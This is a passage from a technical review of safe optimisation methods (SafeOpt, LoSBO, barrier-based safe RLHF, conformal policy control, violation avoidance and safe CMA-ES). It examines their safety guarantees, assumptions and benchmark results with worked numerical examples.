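The rule can also block good candidates. If both settings of the wheeled robot in the earlier genetic algorithm example lie between 0 and 6, L is about 8.5. Candidate A has a margin of 14, so the rule certifies every candidate within 1.65 of it, including the children F and H. The rule blocks E, the controller that tips the robot over, but also G, which ties for the highest fitness among the safe candidates. Neither F nor H improves on the best seed, so this generation makes no progress.

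On bit strings, the shortest possible move changes one bit. If L is the most that flipping one bit can change the safety function, a candidate with a safety margin below L can't be used to certify that any of its neighbours are safe.

### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) combines the Lipschitz rule with a surrogate model to handle noisy measurements. The model, a Gaussian process, gives each candidate a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation sd(x), which is small near tried candidates and grows with distance from them. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of two candidates are expected to be related given the distance between them.

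In the original version, the fitness is also the safety function, so every trial must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. Each round runs as follows.

1. Confidence bounds. For every candidate, the algorithm computes the interval μ(x) ± β·sd(x), where β is a multiplier that sets how cautious it is. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so the bounds never widen.
2. Safe set. The algorithm applies the Lipschitz rule to the lower bound of each candidate already in the safe set. If the lower bound exceeds the threshold by a, everything within a/L joins the set.
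3. Maximisers. These are the safe candidates that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every safe candidate's lower bound.
4. Expanders. These are the safe candidates that could enlarge the safe set if their true value turned out to be as high as their upper bound.
5. Evaluation. The algorithm tries the maximiser or expander with the widest interval and updates the model.

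Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and a safe candidate's interval runs from 3 to 5. That candidate certifies every candidate within a distance of 1.5, but if its true value were 5, it would certify every candidate within 2.5. A candidate 2 away is not yet certified, and testing the first candidate again could certify it.

If every interval contains the true value, the lower bounds never exceed the true values and the safe set never contains an unsafe candidate. Sui and colleagues therefore choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals hold for all candidates and all rounds at once. Under that condition, the algorithm also gets within a chosen ε of the best safely reachable value after a finite number of rounds. That number grows with the size of the reachable set and, roughly, with 1/ε².

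The theorem requires at least one safe seed, a valid L, bounded noise that averages zero, and an upper bound on the function's norm. The norm measures the function's size and roughness relative to the chosen kernel.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety functions and gives a proof. A new candidate needs a certificate for every safety function, but the certificates can come from different tried candidates. For example, tests of one nearby controller may show that a new controller won't make the robot overheat, and tests of another may show that it won't make the robot tip over.

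### Why SafeOpt may miss the best safe candidate

SafeOpt expands its safe set outwards from the seeds, so it can reach only candidates connected to them through other safe candidates. Suppose a setting is safe from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5, the best value is at 4, and the only seed is at 1. SafeOpt can't reach 4, even with perfect measurements, because a correct certificate covers only safe candidates and so can't extend across the gap between 2 and 3. Noise can shrink the reachable region further, because a search that measures values only to within ε can't pass through a section where the safety margin is ε or less.

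This makes the choice of seeds important. A seed in each safe region would let the search explore both, which is one advantage of starting with a varied population.

In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tuned mobile network antennas in simulation. They gave the model data from a similar antenna before the search began, which in one example created three separate safe regions. SafeOpt's theorem assumes noisy measurements of the antenna being tuned, so it doesn't cover the borrowed data without a further assumption about how similar the two antennas are.

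### When practical settings void the guarantee

The original formula for β is very conservative. It includes a term for the complexity of the kernel, and this term usually grows during the run. Even if the term is only 1, with δ = 0.05 the intervals extend more than 200 standard deviations on either side of the prediction by round 10, so they can rarely be used to certify any point as safe.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as β = 2 or β = 3. The theorem does not apply to these versions. If the spinal stimulation trials also used such a rule, the absence of unsafe patterns there is experimental evidence for the method, without a formal guarantee.

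To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function fell outside the model's intervals at one or more points in an average of 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. They also ran the search algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. In the table, performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum.

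| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
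| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The three versions with a norm limit use a newer formula for β, which gives narrower intervals than the original and keeps the guarantee. With the correct limit, every run was safe, but almost a third never started exploring. A limit that was too low caused violations even though the user asked for a failure probability of 1%.

The norm is therefore the main obstacle. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it. Measurements of the function mostly yield lower limits, which are no use for safety. Choosing a very high limit tends to stop exploration, and nobody has a good way to judge how high the limit needs to be.

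Their alternative, LoSBO, takes the surrogate model out of the safety decision. After measuring a value y at a candidate x, it adds another candidate x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true value at x is at least y − E, so the Lipschitz rule guarantees that x′ is safe. This holds with certainty, not only with high probability, as long as L and E are correct. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe candidate to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

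LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a near-optimal reachable candidate. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes fails to explore properly, although this didn't happen in their experiments. Its safety guarantee also assumes that noise never exceeds a fixed limit, E. The usual Gaussian noise model has no such limit, and a single sensor error larger than E could admit an unsafe candidate.

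The experiment behind the table computed L from the test function itself and added 10%, which isn't possible when the function is unknown, so its zero violations don't show that L is easy to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during the search, since the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. They suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulator, which is easier than deriving a norm but can still give a wrong value.

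In a follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms relying on a norm bound are safe in practice. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids the Lipschitz constant and determines safety directly from the Gaussian process. The user has one less number to supply, but safety then depends entirely on the model's intervals, which failed in the 2024 experiments.

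### Filtering offspring with a safe set

Fiedler and colleagues point out that if a set contains only safe candidates, any method of choosing from it is safe. An evolutionary algorithm could therefore work without a Gaussian process, generating offspring by mutation and crossover as usual and discarding those outside the set before evaluating them.

The filter also avoids SafeOpt's need to check every candidate on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three settings. Six settings with 20 values each give 64 million candidates. An evolutionary algorithm needs to check only the offspring it generates, by comparing each one with the safe candidates already tried.

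A search that follows the Lipschitz rule would still have trouble making progress when there are many settings. A Gaussian mutation of 100 settings typically moves a candidate by about 10σ, so σ must be below about a/(10L) for most offspring to land within the certified distance of their parent. On a flat boundary, most longer moves would also be safe, but the rule can't certify them because it allows for the worst case in every direction.

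### A barrier method for random perturbations

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for an algorithm that looks more like an evolution strategy. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm learns only from trials, without derivatives. People judge the responses of a language model or other agent, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters θ to make the responses more helpful. These parameters define a policy, which gives the probability of each response. The policy's average harmlessness must stay above one or more limits.

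The algorithm randomly perturbs a policy's parameters to find out how to improve it. People see the responses of the perturbed policies, so Chen and colleagues require every perturbed policy to meet the limits too.

1. The current policy produces many responses, and evaluators judge whether each one is harmless enough. The algorithm estimates the safety margin for each constraint and subtracts an allowance for error.
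2. The algorithm draws random directions v of length 1 and runs the policies with parameters θ + μv, where μ is now the size of the perturbation. Evaluators compare their responses with those of the current policy, and the algorithm uses the results to estimate which changes improve helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. It chooses an update that increases helpfulness plus η times the sum of the logarithms of the margins. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so this term acts as a barrier that pushes the policy away from the boundary. The number η sets its strength.
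4. It limits the size of the update so that no margin can lose more than half its value.

The theorem guarantees that every policy stays safe over T iterations with probability at least 1 − Tδ. The current policy's margins never fall below cη, where c is a constant, and the perturbed policies' margins never fall below cη/2.

The second part uses the Lipschitz rule again. If a policy has a safety margin of cη, every policy within a distance of cη/L is also safe. The algorithm sets μ to at most half that distance, so if the estimates are accurate, every perturbed policy is safe, however many the algorithm tries.

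The factor T doesn't greatly increase the number of responses needed. To keep the total risk below 1% over 2,000 iterations, δ must be 0.000005. With three constraints, estimating the margins this reliably takes about twice as many responses per iteration as with δ = 0.01, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The guarantee relies on these main assumptions:

- The algorithm starts from a policy known to meet every constraint with some margin.
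- Small parameter changes have a limited effect on the policy's probabilities, and the user knows that limit.
- A known formula links each response's underlying score to the probability of each human judgement.
- Near any boundary, there is a direction that improves all the nearly violated constraints at once.

The last assumption fails if two limits meet at a point where moving away from one means moving towards the other. The constant c also shrinks quickly as the number of constraints grows. In the theorem's most favourable case, c is about 0.08 with one constraint and 0.00001 with three. With c this small, the perturbations must be so small that estimating their effects takes a huge number of comparisons. Doubling the accuracy multiplies the leading term in the number of human judgements by 256.

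In a small artificial problem with three constraints, none of the algorithm's policies violated a constraint in ten runs of 2,000 iterations. An existing method without the barrier violated at least one constraint in about two-thirds of its iterations, but achieved higher helpfulness by the end.

These experiments seem to have used smaller error allowances than the theorem requires. With δ = 0.01 and the larger of the two sample sizes tested, the paper's formula gives an allowance of at least 0.9 per margin, but the starting margins were only 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The results support the algorithm's design, but they don't show that its full guarantee is practical.

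Chen and colleagues also tuned eight parameters attached to a language model, using another model's scores to simulate human judgements. Across three runs, the lowest estimated margin was 0.025 and no perturbed policy was unsafe. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The method without the barrier reached 2.94 but violated the limit in 43.5% of its iterations.

### How far the barrier theorem covers evolution strategies

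An evolution strategy that makes all its offspring from one centre works much like this algorithm, with the centre as the current policy and the offspring as the perturbed policies. If L and a reliable lower limit a on the centre's margin are known, keeping every offspring within a/(2L) of the centre ensures that all of them are safe, regardless of the population size.

Standard Gaussian mutation steps have no maximum length, so the strategy would need to limit them. It could give every mutation the same length or redraw those that are too long. It would also have to evaluate the centre several times to measure its margin.

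The next centre is also safe. It is the average of offspring inside a ball, so it lies inside the ball too and keeps at least half the old margin. The strategy can then measure the new margin and reduce its mutation size to match.

However, repeated halving can bring the margin close to zero, especially when fitness and safety conflict, and the mutations then become too small for useful progress. Chen and colleagues prevent this with the barrier and a limit on the update. Their proof of a minimum margin doesn't apply to an ordinary evolution strategy, which ranks its offspring by fitness and has neither the barrier nor the limit. A strategy could add the barrier to its fitness score, but someone would need to prove that ranking and step-size adaptation preserve the minimum margin.

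The theorem is harder to apply to a genetic algorithm. Each of the many parents would need its own measured margin, and the chance that at least one estimate is wrong grows with the number of parents. Crossover can also produce a child far outside the certified distance of either parent.

Chen and colleagues also define safety differently, as a constraint on a policy's average score, so a policy that counts as safe can still produce an occasional harmful response. A controller for a physical robot that causes a fall in one run out of 100 might satisfy a limit on average harm and still break the robot during the search.

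### Conformal calibration

The methods described so far need some knowledge of how safety varies between candidates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a policy whose average risk is already acceptable and calculates how far a new policy can depart from it. The method builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that use past errors to set limits on future ones.

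Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the new one, which someone has optimised for performance. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at r times the safe policy's probability:

capped policy ∝ min(π, r·π₀)

Suppose the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Only C is unsafe. Capping each of the new policy's probabilities at r times the safe policy's, with r = 2, gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after rescaling. The risk of choosing C is then 40%, down from 70% under the new policy. With r = 1, it is 25%.

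The algorithm doesn't know which actions are unsafe, so it estimates the risk from past trials. It gives more weight to past actions that the capped policy is more likely to choose, and adds an allowance for the worst possible result on the next trial. It starts with a very small r, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises r until the estimated risk would exceed a tolerance α.

If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the expected loss on the next trial to

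α + max(α, 1 − α)·e

where e measures how much the chosen cap would typically change, in relative terms, if one past observation were replaced. With α = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. It applies on average over possible situations and past data sets, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular candidate or run will be safe.

This is a poor fit for the zero-failure standard. Even if e were zero, α would have to be about 0.00001 to meet the earlier target of total risk below 1% over 1,000 evaluations. After n past trials, the allowance for the next trial is at least 1/(n + 1), so the method would need about 100,000 trials without a failure before it could allow any departure from the safe policy.

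The method could in principle wrap an evolutionary proposal step. The safe policy might be small mutations around the seeds, with a measured failure rate, and the new policy the algorithm's current mutation distribution. The probabilities the cap needs are easy to calculate for Gaussian mutation and bit flips. The wrapper could then accept or reject each offspring at random, in the proportions set by the cap, before anyone tests it. Crossover is harder because the calculation has to include every pair of parents that could produce the same child.

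The cap would become restrictive as the population moved away from its seeds. If 16 settings have each moved by one mutation standard deviation, a typical offspring is about 3,000 times more probable under the current distribution than under the original one. A small cap would reject nearly all such offspring, and a cap large enough to admit them would require a lot of evidence about that region.

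Prinster and colleagues tested part of this idea on artificial sequence-design problems. They used a genetic algorithm to generate the first data from one feasible sequence, then trained a small language model to propose improvements. Without the cap, more than 80% of proposals became infeasible. The cap kept this rate under control. With tolerances above 0.6, it also gave slightly better final results than having no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations.

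Infeasible sequences in this test caused no harm, but a tolerance of 0.6 would be far too high for a patient or a robot. The theorem covers only exact weights, while the experiments used approximate ones because exact weights take too long to compute. For evolutionary search, the method therefore looks most useful when failures do little harm and the aim is to limit their average rate.

### Comparison of the guarantees

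| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz rule with noisy measurements (LoSBO) | Safe seed, valid L, firm limit on measurement error | Every trial is safe with certainty | Small steps if L is high; no guarantee of finding the best reachable candidate |
| SafeOpt with valid intervals | Safe seed, valid L, suitable kernel, limit on the function's norm, bounded noise | All trials are safe and the search gets close to the best reachable value, with probability at least 1 − δ | Many runs may never start exploring; the grid limits the number of settings |
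| SafeOpt with β = 2 | Safe seed, valid L, and a hope that the intervals are wide enough | None | Violations in up to 28.6% of runs on one test function |
| Barrier method with random perturbations | Safe starting policy, known smoothness limits, known model of human judgements, a direction that improves all nearly violated constraints | Every policy meets the limits on average harm, with probability at least 1 − Tδ | Very many judgements, tiny perturbations with several constraints |
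| Conformal policy control | Policy with acceptable risk, computable probabilities, stable environment and calibration | Expected loss stays close to or below α | Many past trials if α is small; little freedom to move far from the safe policy |

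## Benchmark tests of rejecting unsafe candidates

Before evaluating new offspring, an evolutionary algorithm can discard any that resemble candidates already found to be unsafe. This filter needs no Lipschitz constant or surrogate model, but it does not guarantee safety, so only experiments can show how well it works.

### Violation avoidance

Kaji, Ikeda and Kita (2009), in *Avoidance of constraint violation for experiment-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, proposed a filter of this kind called violation avoidance, which came out of work on engines at Yamaha Motor. Kaji (2008), in the thesis *Automotive Engine Calibration with Experiment-Based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, had evolved control settings directly on a test engine, so engineers did not need to build an accurate model of it. One technique from the thesis uses past measurements to predict which offspring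 will perform well, and tests only those on the engine. Violation avoidance makes a similar check for danger, to prevent extreme trials, which exceed a limit by so much that they could break the engine or the measuring instruments.

The method replaces the step in which the algorithm generates offspring:

1. Create an offspring by the usual crossover and mutation.
2. Find the nearest candidate among all those already tried, using a weighted distance.
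3. If that candidate was safe, evaluate the offspring. If it was unsafe, discard the offspring and return to step 1.

The 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues notes that the method works with other evolutionary algorithms, with binary or continuous settings, and with one or more safety constraints. It requires only a record of whether each past candidate was safe, so it still works when a failed trial returns no measurement.

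The wheeled robot from the earlier example shows what the rule can and can't do. After one generation, the algorithm has tried eight controllers, and only E, at (5, 5), has tipped the robot over, which happens whenever v × w exceeds 20. The table shows how the rule would treat three possible offspring if all the weights were equal.

| Offspring (v, w) | v × w | Nearest tried candidate | Decision | Result |
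|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 5) | 22.5 | E, unsafe, 0.5 away | Reject | Prevents a fall |
| (3.5, 6) | 21 | C, safe, 1.1 away | Evaluate | The robot tips over |
| (4.5, 4) | 18 | E, unsafe, 1.1 away | Reject | Loses a safe controller with a fitness of 8.5 |

The third offspring would have been the best safe controller so far, since C and G have a fitness of 8. The second passes because the rule doesn't account for how close C is to the limit or how far C is from the offspring. An offspring can be very different from everything the algorithm has tried and still pass, as long as its nearest neighbour was safe. The Lipschitz rule uses both the neighbour's closeness to the limit and its distance from the offspring.

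The weights control how cautious the rule is. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with separate weights for safe and unsafe candidates. If the algorithm multiplies the distance to every safe candidate by 1.7, the safe candidate C counts as 1.9 away from the offspring at (3.5, 6), while the unsafe candidate E is 1.8 away, so the rule correctly rejects the offspring. But it also rejects (3.9, 4.5), a safe controller with a fitness of 8.4 that equal weights would have let through.

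If the search starts with only safe seeds, every candidate in its history is safe until the first unsafe evaluation. During that time the nearest neighbour is always safe, so violation avoidance rejects nothing, whatever weights are chosen, and the algorithm behaves exactly as it would without the rule.

Engineers could give the rule some examples in advance by entering failures from past accidents into the history. They could also label a candidate as unsafe when it passes a warning limit, well before any damage occurs. The rule would then learn from warnings, although a large enough first mistake could still overshoot the limit and cause damage.

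### Cautious and bold settings in lethal environments

Even without a filter, an algorithm can take fewer risks if its designer changes ordinary settings such as the mutation strength. Allmendinger and Knowles tested this in simulations with a stock of 30 capsules, where each lethal candidate destroys one. The search keeps lethal candidates out of the population and avoids testing the same string twice, but it doesn't use the lethal candidates to predict which others are dangerous.

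They compared three optimisers:

- A genetic algorithm chooses each parent by tournament, optionally applies crossover, and keeps the best of the parents and offspring.
- A second version of it takes all its parents from the fittest candidates in the population. In these experiments there was always a single best candidate, so every offspring was a mutant of it.
- A population of hill-climbers has no competition between its members. Each one mutates separately and moves to the mutant if the mutant is at least as fit and not lethal.

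The candidates were strings of 50 bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and those of K other bits. When K is high, flipping one bit can change many contributions at once, which makes the fitness function rugged. A second parameter, α, controls how unevenly influence is spread across the bits. When α is high, a few bits affect the contributions of many others, so a wrong value in one of those few can greatly reduce fitness.

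The table shows some of the results for K = 10 and α = 2, one of the harder problems. The values are the average best fitness over 100 runs, with and without the lethal threshold.

| Optimiser and settings | With lethal candidates | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants of the best candidate, one bit flipped | 0.710 | 0.721 |
| Genetic algorithm, tournaments of four, one bit flipped | 0.707 | 0.728 |
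| Same, but two bits flipped | 0.677 | 0.729 |
| Same, but one bit flipped and crossover in half of cases | 0.694 | 0.727 |
| Genetic algorithm, parents chosen at random, crossover in half of cases, each bit flipped with probability 1/50 | 0.647 | 0.729 |
| Hill-climbers, one bit flipped | 0.665 | 0.743 |
| Random sampling | 0.632 | 0.652 |

The four versions of the genetic algorithm performed almost equally when no candidates were lethal. When some were, the versions with cautious settings did much better. The hill-climbers went from the best result in the table to one of the worst. They search independently, so they stay spread out, which normally keeps a search from settling on a poor solution too early but here led them to try more lethal candidates.

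Bold settings performed badly because they used up the stock of capsules. On rugged problems with unequal bits, a genetic algorithm with fairly traditional settings ran out after an average of about 25 of its 200 generations. It flipped each bit with probability 1/50, so it flipped one bit on average but sometimes several. Since the algorithm never tests an unchanged copy, about 42% of the mutants it tested would have differed from their parent in at least two bits.

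The advantage of caution depended on the problem. With K = 4, most versions of the genetic algorithm scored between 0.69 and 0.724 with lethal candidates, and the best used crossover in a quarter of cases. Allmendinger and Knowles also found that, for a fixed total number of evaluations, testing many capsules for a few generations worked better than testing a few capsules for many generations. They conclude that a team should spend more on building prototypes at the start and less on prolonging the tests. In other experiments, an algorithm that learned when to change its settings did well by becoming more random only near the end, and only if enough capsules remained.

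Strong selection is a cautious setting here because the lethal candidates are those with low fitness. If fitness and safety conflicted, selecting strongly could be the wrong advice. Changing fewer bits at once depends less on fitness and safety agreeing, because it limits how much an offspring can differ from a safe parent.

None of these settings predicts whether a particular candidate is lethal. Allmendinger and Knowles left that for future work, suggesting a filter based on the assumption that similar candidates have similar fitness.

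### The 2022 comparison

In their 2022 benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared an evolutionary algorithm using violation avoidance with four methods based on Gaussian processes. They also included the same evolutionary algorithm without violation avoidance, which ignores safety. They describe the study as the first to compare these two families of methods.

The Gaussian-process methods were SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and a modified version of each. Safe-UCB always tries the safe candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. The modified versions don't use a Lipschitz constant and instead treat a candidate as safe if its lower confidence bound is above the threshold. All four used β = 2, so SafeOpt's guarantee didn't apply to them.

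There were two test functions, each with two settings between −5 and 5. The fitness was also the safety function in both cases.

The Sphere function has one peak, at (0, 0), and falls with the square of the distance from it. Kim and colleagues set the safety threshold at the 95th percentile of the function's values, so 5% of the search space was safe. The safe region is a disc with a radius of about 1.26.

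The Styblinski–Tang function has four peaks:

| Peak | Position (approximate) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, the global optimum | (−2.9, −2.9) | 78.3 |
| Top left | (−2.9, 2.7) | 64.2 |
| Bottom right | (2.7, −2.9) | 64.2 |
| Top right | (2.7, 2.7) | 50.1 |

With the threshold at the 65th percentile, the three highest peaks are in one connected safe region and the top-right peak is in another. At the 75th percentile, unsafe regions separate all four peaks.

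Each algorithm ran 20 times on each problem, with 100 evaluations per run. All the algorithms started from the same sets of 2 or 10 safe seeds, and every measurement included a little noise. The evolutionary algorithms used crossover in 80% of cases and mutations with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Kim and colleagues gave SafeOpt and Safe-UCB an important advantage by calculating the steepest slope of each test function and supplying it as the Lipschitz constant. They warn that results could be worse without this information.

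### More seeds and the small gain from the filter

On the Sphere function, the algorithms found good solutions faster and more reliably with ten seeds than with two. The evolutionary algorithms also made more unsafe evaluations with ten seeds, while the Gaussian-process methods, except for Safe-UCB, made fewer. Each extra seed gives a Gaussian process another measurement, which makes the model more certain about which candidates are safe.

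For the evolutionary algorithms, increasing the number of seeds to ten also increased the population to ten, so the experiment doesn't show that extra knowledge makes an evolutionary algorithm less safe. A version with ten seeds in its history and a population of two would have separated the effects.

Crossover probably caused many of these violations. A mutation typically changes a setting by only 0.1, which is small compared with the disc's radius. But if parents were drawn at random from the disc, crossover alone would put about 4% of the first offspring outside it. With only two seeds, there is just one pair to combine, and the population soon becomes nearly uniform.

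Violation avoidance made little difference, producing slightly fewer unsafe evaluations than the unfiltered algorithm in most cases and never more. Kim and colleagues suggest that a nearest neighbour is a poor indicator of safety when unsafe evaluations are rare. This is consistent with the rule, which rejects few candidates when the history contains few failures.

SafeOpt and Safe-UCB did well on the Sphere function but hardly improved on their seeds on the Styblinski–Tang function. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Lipschitz constant made the algorithms too cautious, because the Styblinski–Tang function is much steeper at the edges of the search space than in the safe regions. A rough calculation suggests another cause as well. On both functions, a perfectly measured seed at the top of a peak would certify only candidates within about 0.1 to 0.2 of it, so the steep edges don't explain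 why SafeOpt did well on one function but not the other. The Gaussian process may have fitted the Styblinski–Tang function less well.

### Reaching a disconnected safe region

The location of the seeds mattered a great deal on the Styblinski–Tang function. When all the seeds were near the top-right peak, no algorithm left that region. When they were all near one of the two middle peaks, only modified Safe-UCB found a higher peak. It did so only with the lower threshold, and it made many unsafe evaluations in the process.

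In a third set of runs, half the seeds came from the top-left region and half from the bottom-right. With ten seeds, both evolutionary algorithms could reach the global optimum, even when an unsafe region separated it from every seed. SafeOpt, by design, can't cross such a region. The evolutionary algorithms achieved clearly better fitness than the Gaussian-process methods at the higher threshold. However, they made more unsafe evaluations than every Gaussian-process method except modified Safe-UCB.

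Kim and colleagues attribute the success to the varied information in the seeds. They don't test how the algorithms made the jump, but uniform crossover is a likely explanation. Suppose the parents are at the two middle peaks, (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9). A child that takes its first setting from the first parent and its second from the other is at (−2.9, −2.9), the global optimum, so the search doesn't have to cross the unsafe region in between. Mutation would have to change one setting by more than 50 standard deviations to get there in one step.

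The results with seeds near only one middle peak support this inference. Crossover then had no solutions from a second region to combine, and neither evolutionary algorithm found the global optimum, even at the lower threshold, where a safe path led to it.

The jump would also happen often. If half the population is near each peak, about one pair of parents in five produces such a child. A generation of ten offspring comes from five pairs, so the chance of at least one jump in the first generation is about two in three.

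This works because each setting contributes separately to the fitness. The best value for the first setting is −2.9 whatever the second one is, so crossover can combine the better half of each parent. If the settings interacted, crossover could combine two values that are dangerous together, as with the two drugs whose doses add up.

Even on this function, a crossover that makes the jump can also produce an unsafe child. Every such crossover produces a second child, which takes the two remaining values and lands near the top-right peak. Because the contributions add up, the two children have the same total fitness as their parents, so the second child loses whatever fitness the first gains. For example, the seeds (−2.9, 1.5) and (2, −2.9) have fitness values of about 51 and 58, and their children score 78 and 31. The higher safety threshold works out at about 39, so both parents are safe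 but the second child is not. By a rough calculation, about half of these second children would be unsafe if the seeds were spread at random over the two regions.

### A safety budget of zero

Kim and colleagues also ran the comparison with a safety budget of zero, which ended each run at its first unsafe evaluation. On the Sphere function, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, the two methods with the exact Lipschitz constant, still converged efficiently.

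On the Styblinski–Tang function with the higher threshold, violation avoidance did extremely badly because its runs failed early. Modified SafeOpt and modified Safe-UCB became the best methods. Modified SafeOpt tended to settle on the nearest peak instead of searching for a higher one, which limited its fitness but kept it away from unsafe points. Violation avoidance's results also varied much more from run to run than those of the best Gaussian-process methods.

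These early failures are not surprising, since the filter rejects nothing until the first failure, which ends the run under this budget. Violation avoidance therefore had no effect in this experiment. The unsafe second children may also explain why the failures came so soon, because the crossovers that reach the global optimum can begin in the first generation.

Modified SafeOpt made no unsafe evaluations in 20 runs on the Styblinski–Tang function when the seeds came from both middle regions. With so few runs, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% of runs having unsafe evaluations.

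### How well the verdict holds

Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general, but that they "have the potential to become safe optimizers", for example with filters like violation avoidance. The first conclusion is well supported. Unsafe evaluations on one ordinary problem are enough to refute a claim of general safety, and the algorithms made unsafe evaluations on both functions.

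The evidence for the second half is much weaker, partly because the benchmark favoured evolutionary search. Fitness and safety were fully compatible in every problem, which helps even an algorithm that ignores safety to avoid unsafe candidates.

The mutation size was favourable too. Kim and colleagues chose the mutation and crossover settings after preliminary experiments. This is reasonable in a simulation, but on a physical machine those experiments would themselves mean trying candidates that might be unsafe.

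The results are harder to interpret because the populations had only two or ten candidates. Populations this small explore less than typical ones, which probably reduced the number of violations. The short runs may also have understated the value of violation avoidance, because a longer run would give the filter more failures to use. But each failure is an unsafe evaluation, so a filter that improves by collecting failures is useful only when the safety budget is fairly large.

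Filtering was also easier because the tests had only two dimensions. A grid with ten values per setting takes 100 evaluations for two settings but 10 billion for ten, so with ten settings the nearest tried candidate would usually be much further away and a poorer guide to safety.

Uchida and colleagues later included violation avoidance for comparison in experiments with continuous settings (2024) and bit strings (2026), and in both it failed to suppress unsafe evaluations effectively. The potential that Kim and colleagues describe therefore depends on finding a better filter, in particular one that can reject a dangerous candidate before any unsafe evaluation has occurred.

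## Benchmark tests of moving candidates into an estimated safe region

Two newer algorithms, safe CMA-ES and safe ASNG, use each candidate's measured safety margin as well as whether it was safe. If the margin shrinks from one safe candidate to the next, the algorithm can identify the dangerous direction before any candidate crosses the limit.

Uchida and colleagues published safe CMA-ES, which optimises continuous variables, in 2024. Safe ASNG, which works on bit strings, followed at the GECCO conference in July 2026. Both algorithms estimate a Lipschitz constant from past measurements and use it to define a safe region around the safe candidates they have tried. If an offspring falls outside the region, they move it inside instead of discarding it.

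### How CMA-ES works

Safe CMA-ES adds safety steps to CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. CMA-ES draws each generation from a Gaussian distribution with three adjustable parts: a centre c, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which describes the shape of the cloud of offspring. To make an offspring x, it draws a list z of standard normal numbers and computes

x = c + σ√C z

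The algorithm evaluates the offspring, ranks them by fitness and adjusts the three parts:

- The centre moves to a weighted average of the better half of the offspring, with the most weight on the best.
- The step size grows if the centre's recent moves point in similar directions, and shrinks if they cancel each other out.
- The covariance matrix stretches the cloud along directions that recently produced good offspring.

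If good solutions lie along a narrow diagonal ridge, the cloud gradually becomes narrow and diagonal too. *cmaes* (2024), a paper on a Python library for the method, describes the method as especially strong when settings interact, when fitness is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, and when the fitness function is rugged. Generations are small; Uchida and colleagues used 8 offspring for 5 settings and 12 for 20 in their tests.

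### One generation of safe CMA-ES

1. Rescaling. The algorithm takes the candidates from the last five generations and expresses each one in units of the current Gaussian, z = (√C)⁻¹(x − c)/σ. A distance of 1 now means one standard deviation in every direction.
2. Safe region. It draws a ball around each safe candidate, with a radius equal to the candidate's safety margin divided by L. If there are several safety functions, it uses the smallest of the radii. The balls together form the estimated safe region.
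3. Sampling. It draws a new offspring z in the usual way.
4. Projection. If z lies outside every ball, the algorithm finds the ball whose surface is nearest and moves z in a straight line towards that ball's centre until it reaches the surface.
5. Evaluation. It tries the moved offspring and measures both fitness and safety.
6. Update. After the whole generation, it adjusts the Gaussian and estimates L again.

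The projection in step 4 is

new z = k·z + (1 − k)·z_near, where k = min(1, radius/distance)

Here z_near is the centre of the chosen ball, and the distance is measured from z_near to z. For example, the wheeled robot's safe parent at v = 4, w = 3 had a margin of 8. If the Gaussian is centred on this parent and is round with σ = 1, and the algorithm estimates L at 40, the ball around the parent has a radius of 8/40 = 0.2. An offspring drawn at z = (0.3, 0.4) is 0.5 away, so k = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The algorithm moves it to (0.12, 0.16), and the robot drives with the settings (4.12, 3.16) instead of (4.3, 3.4).

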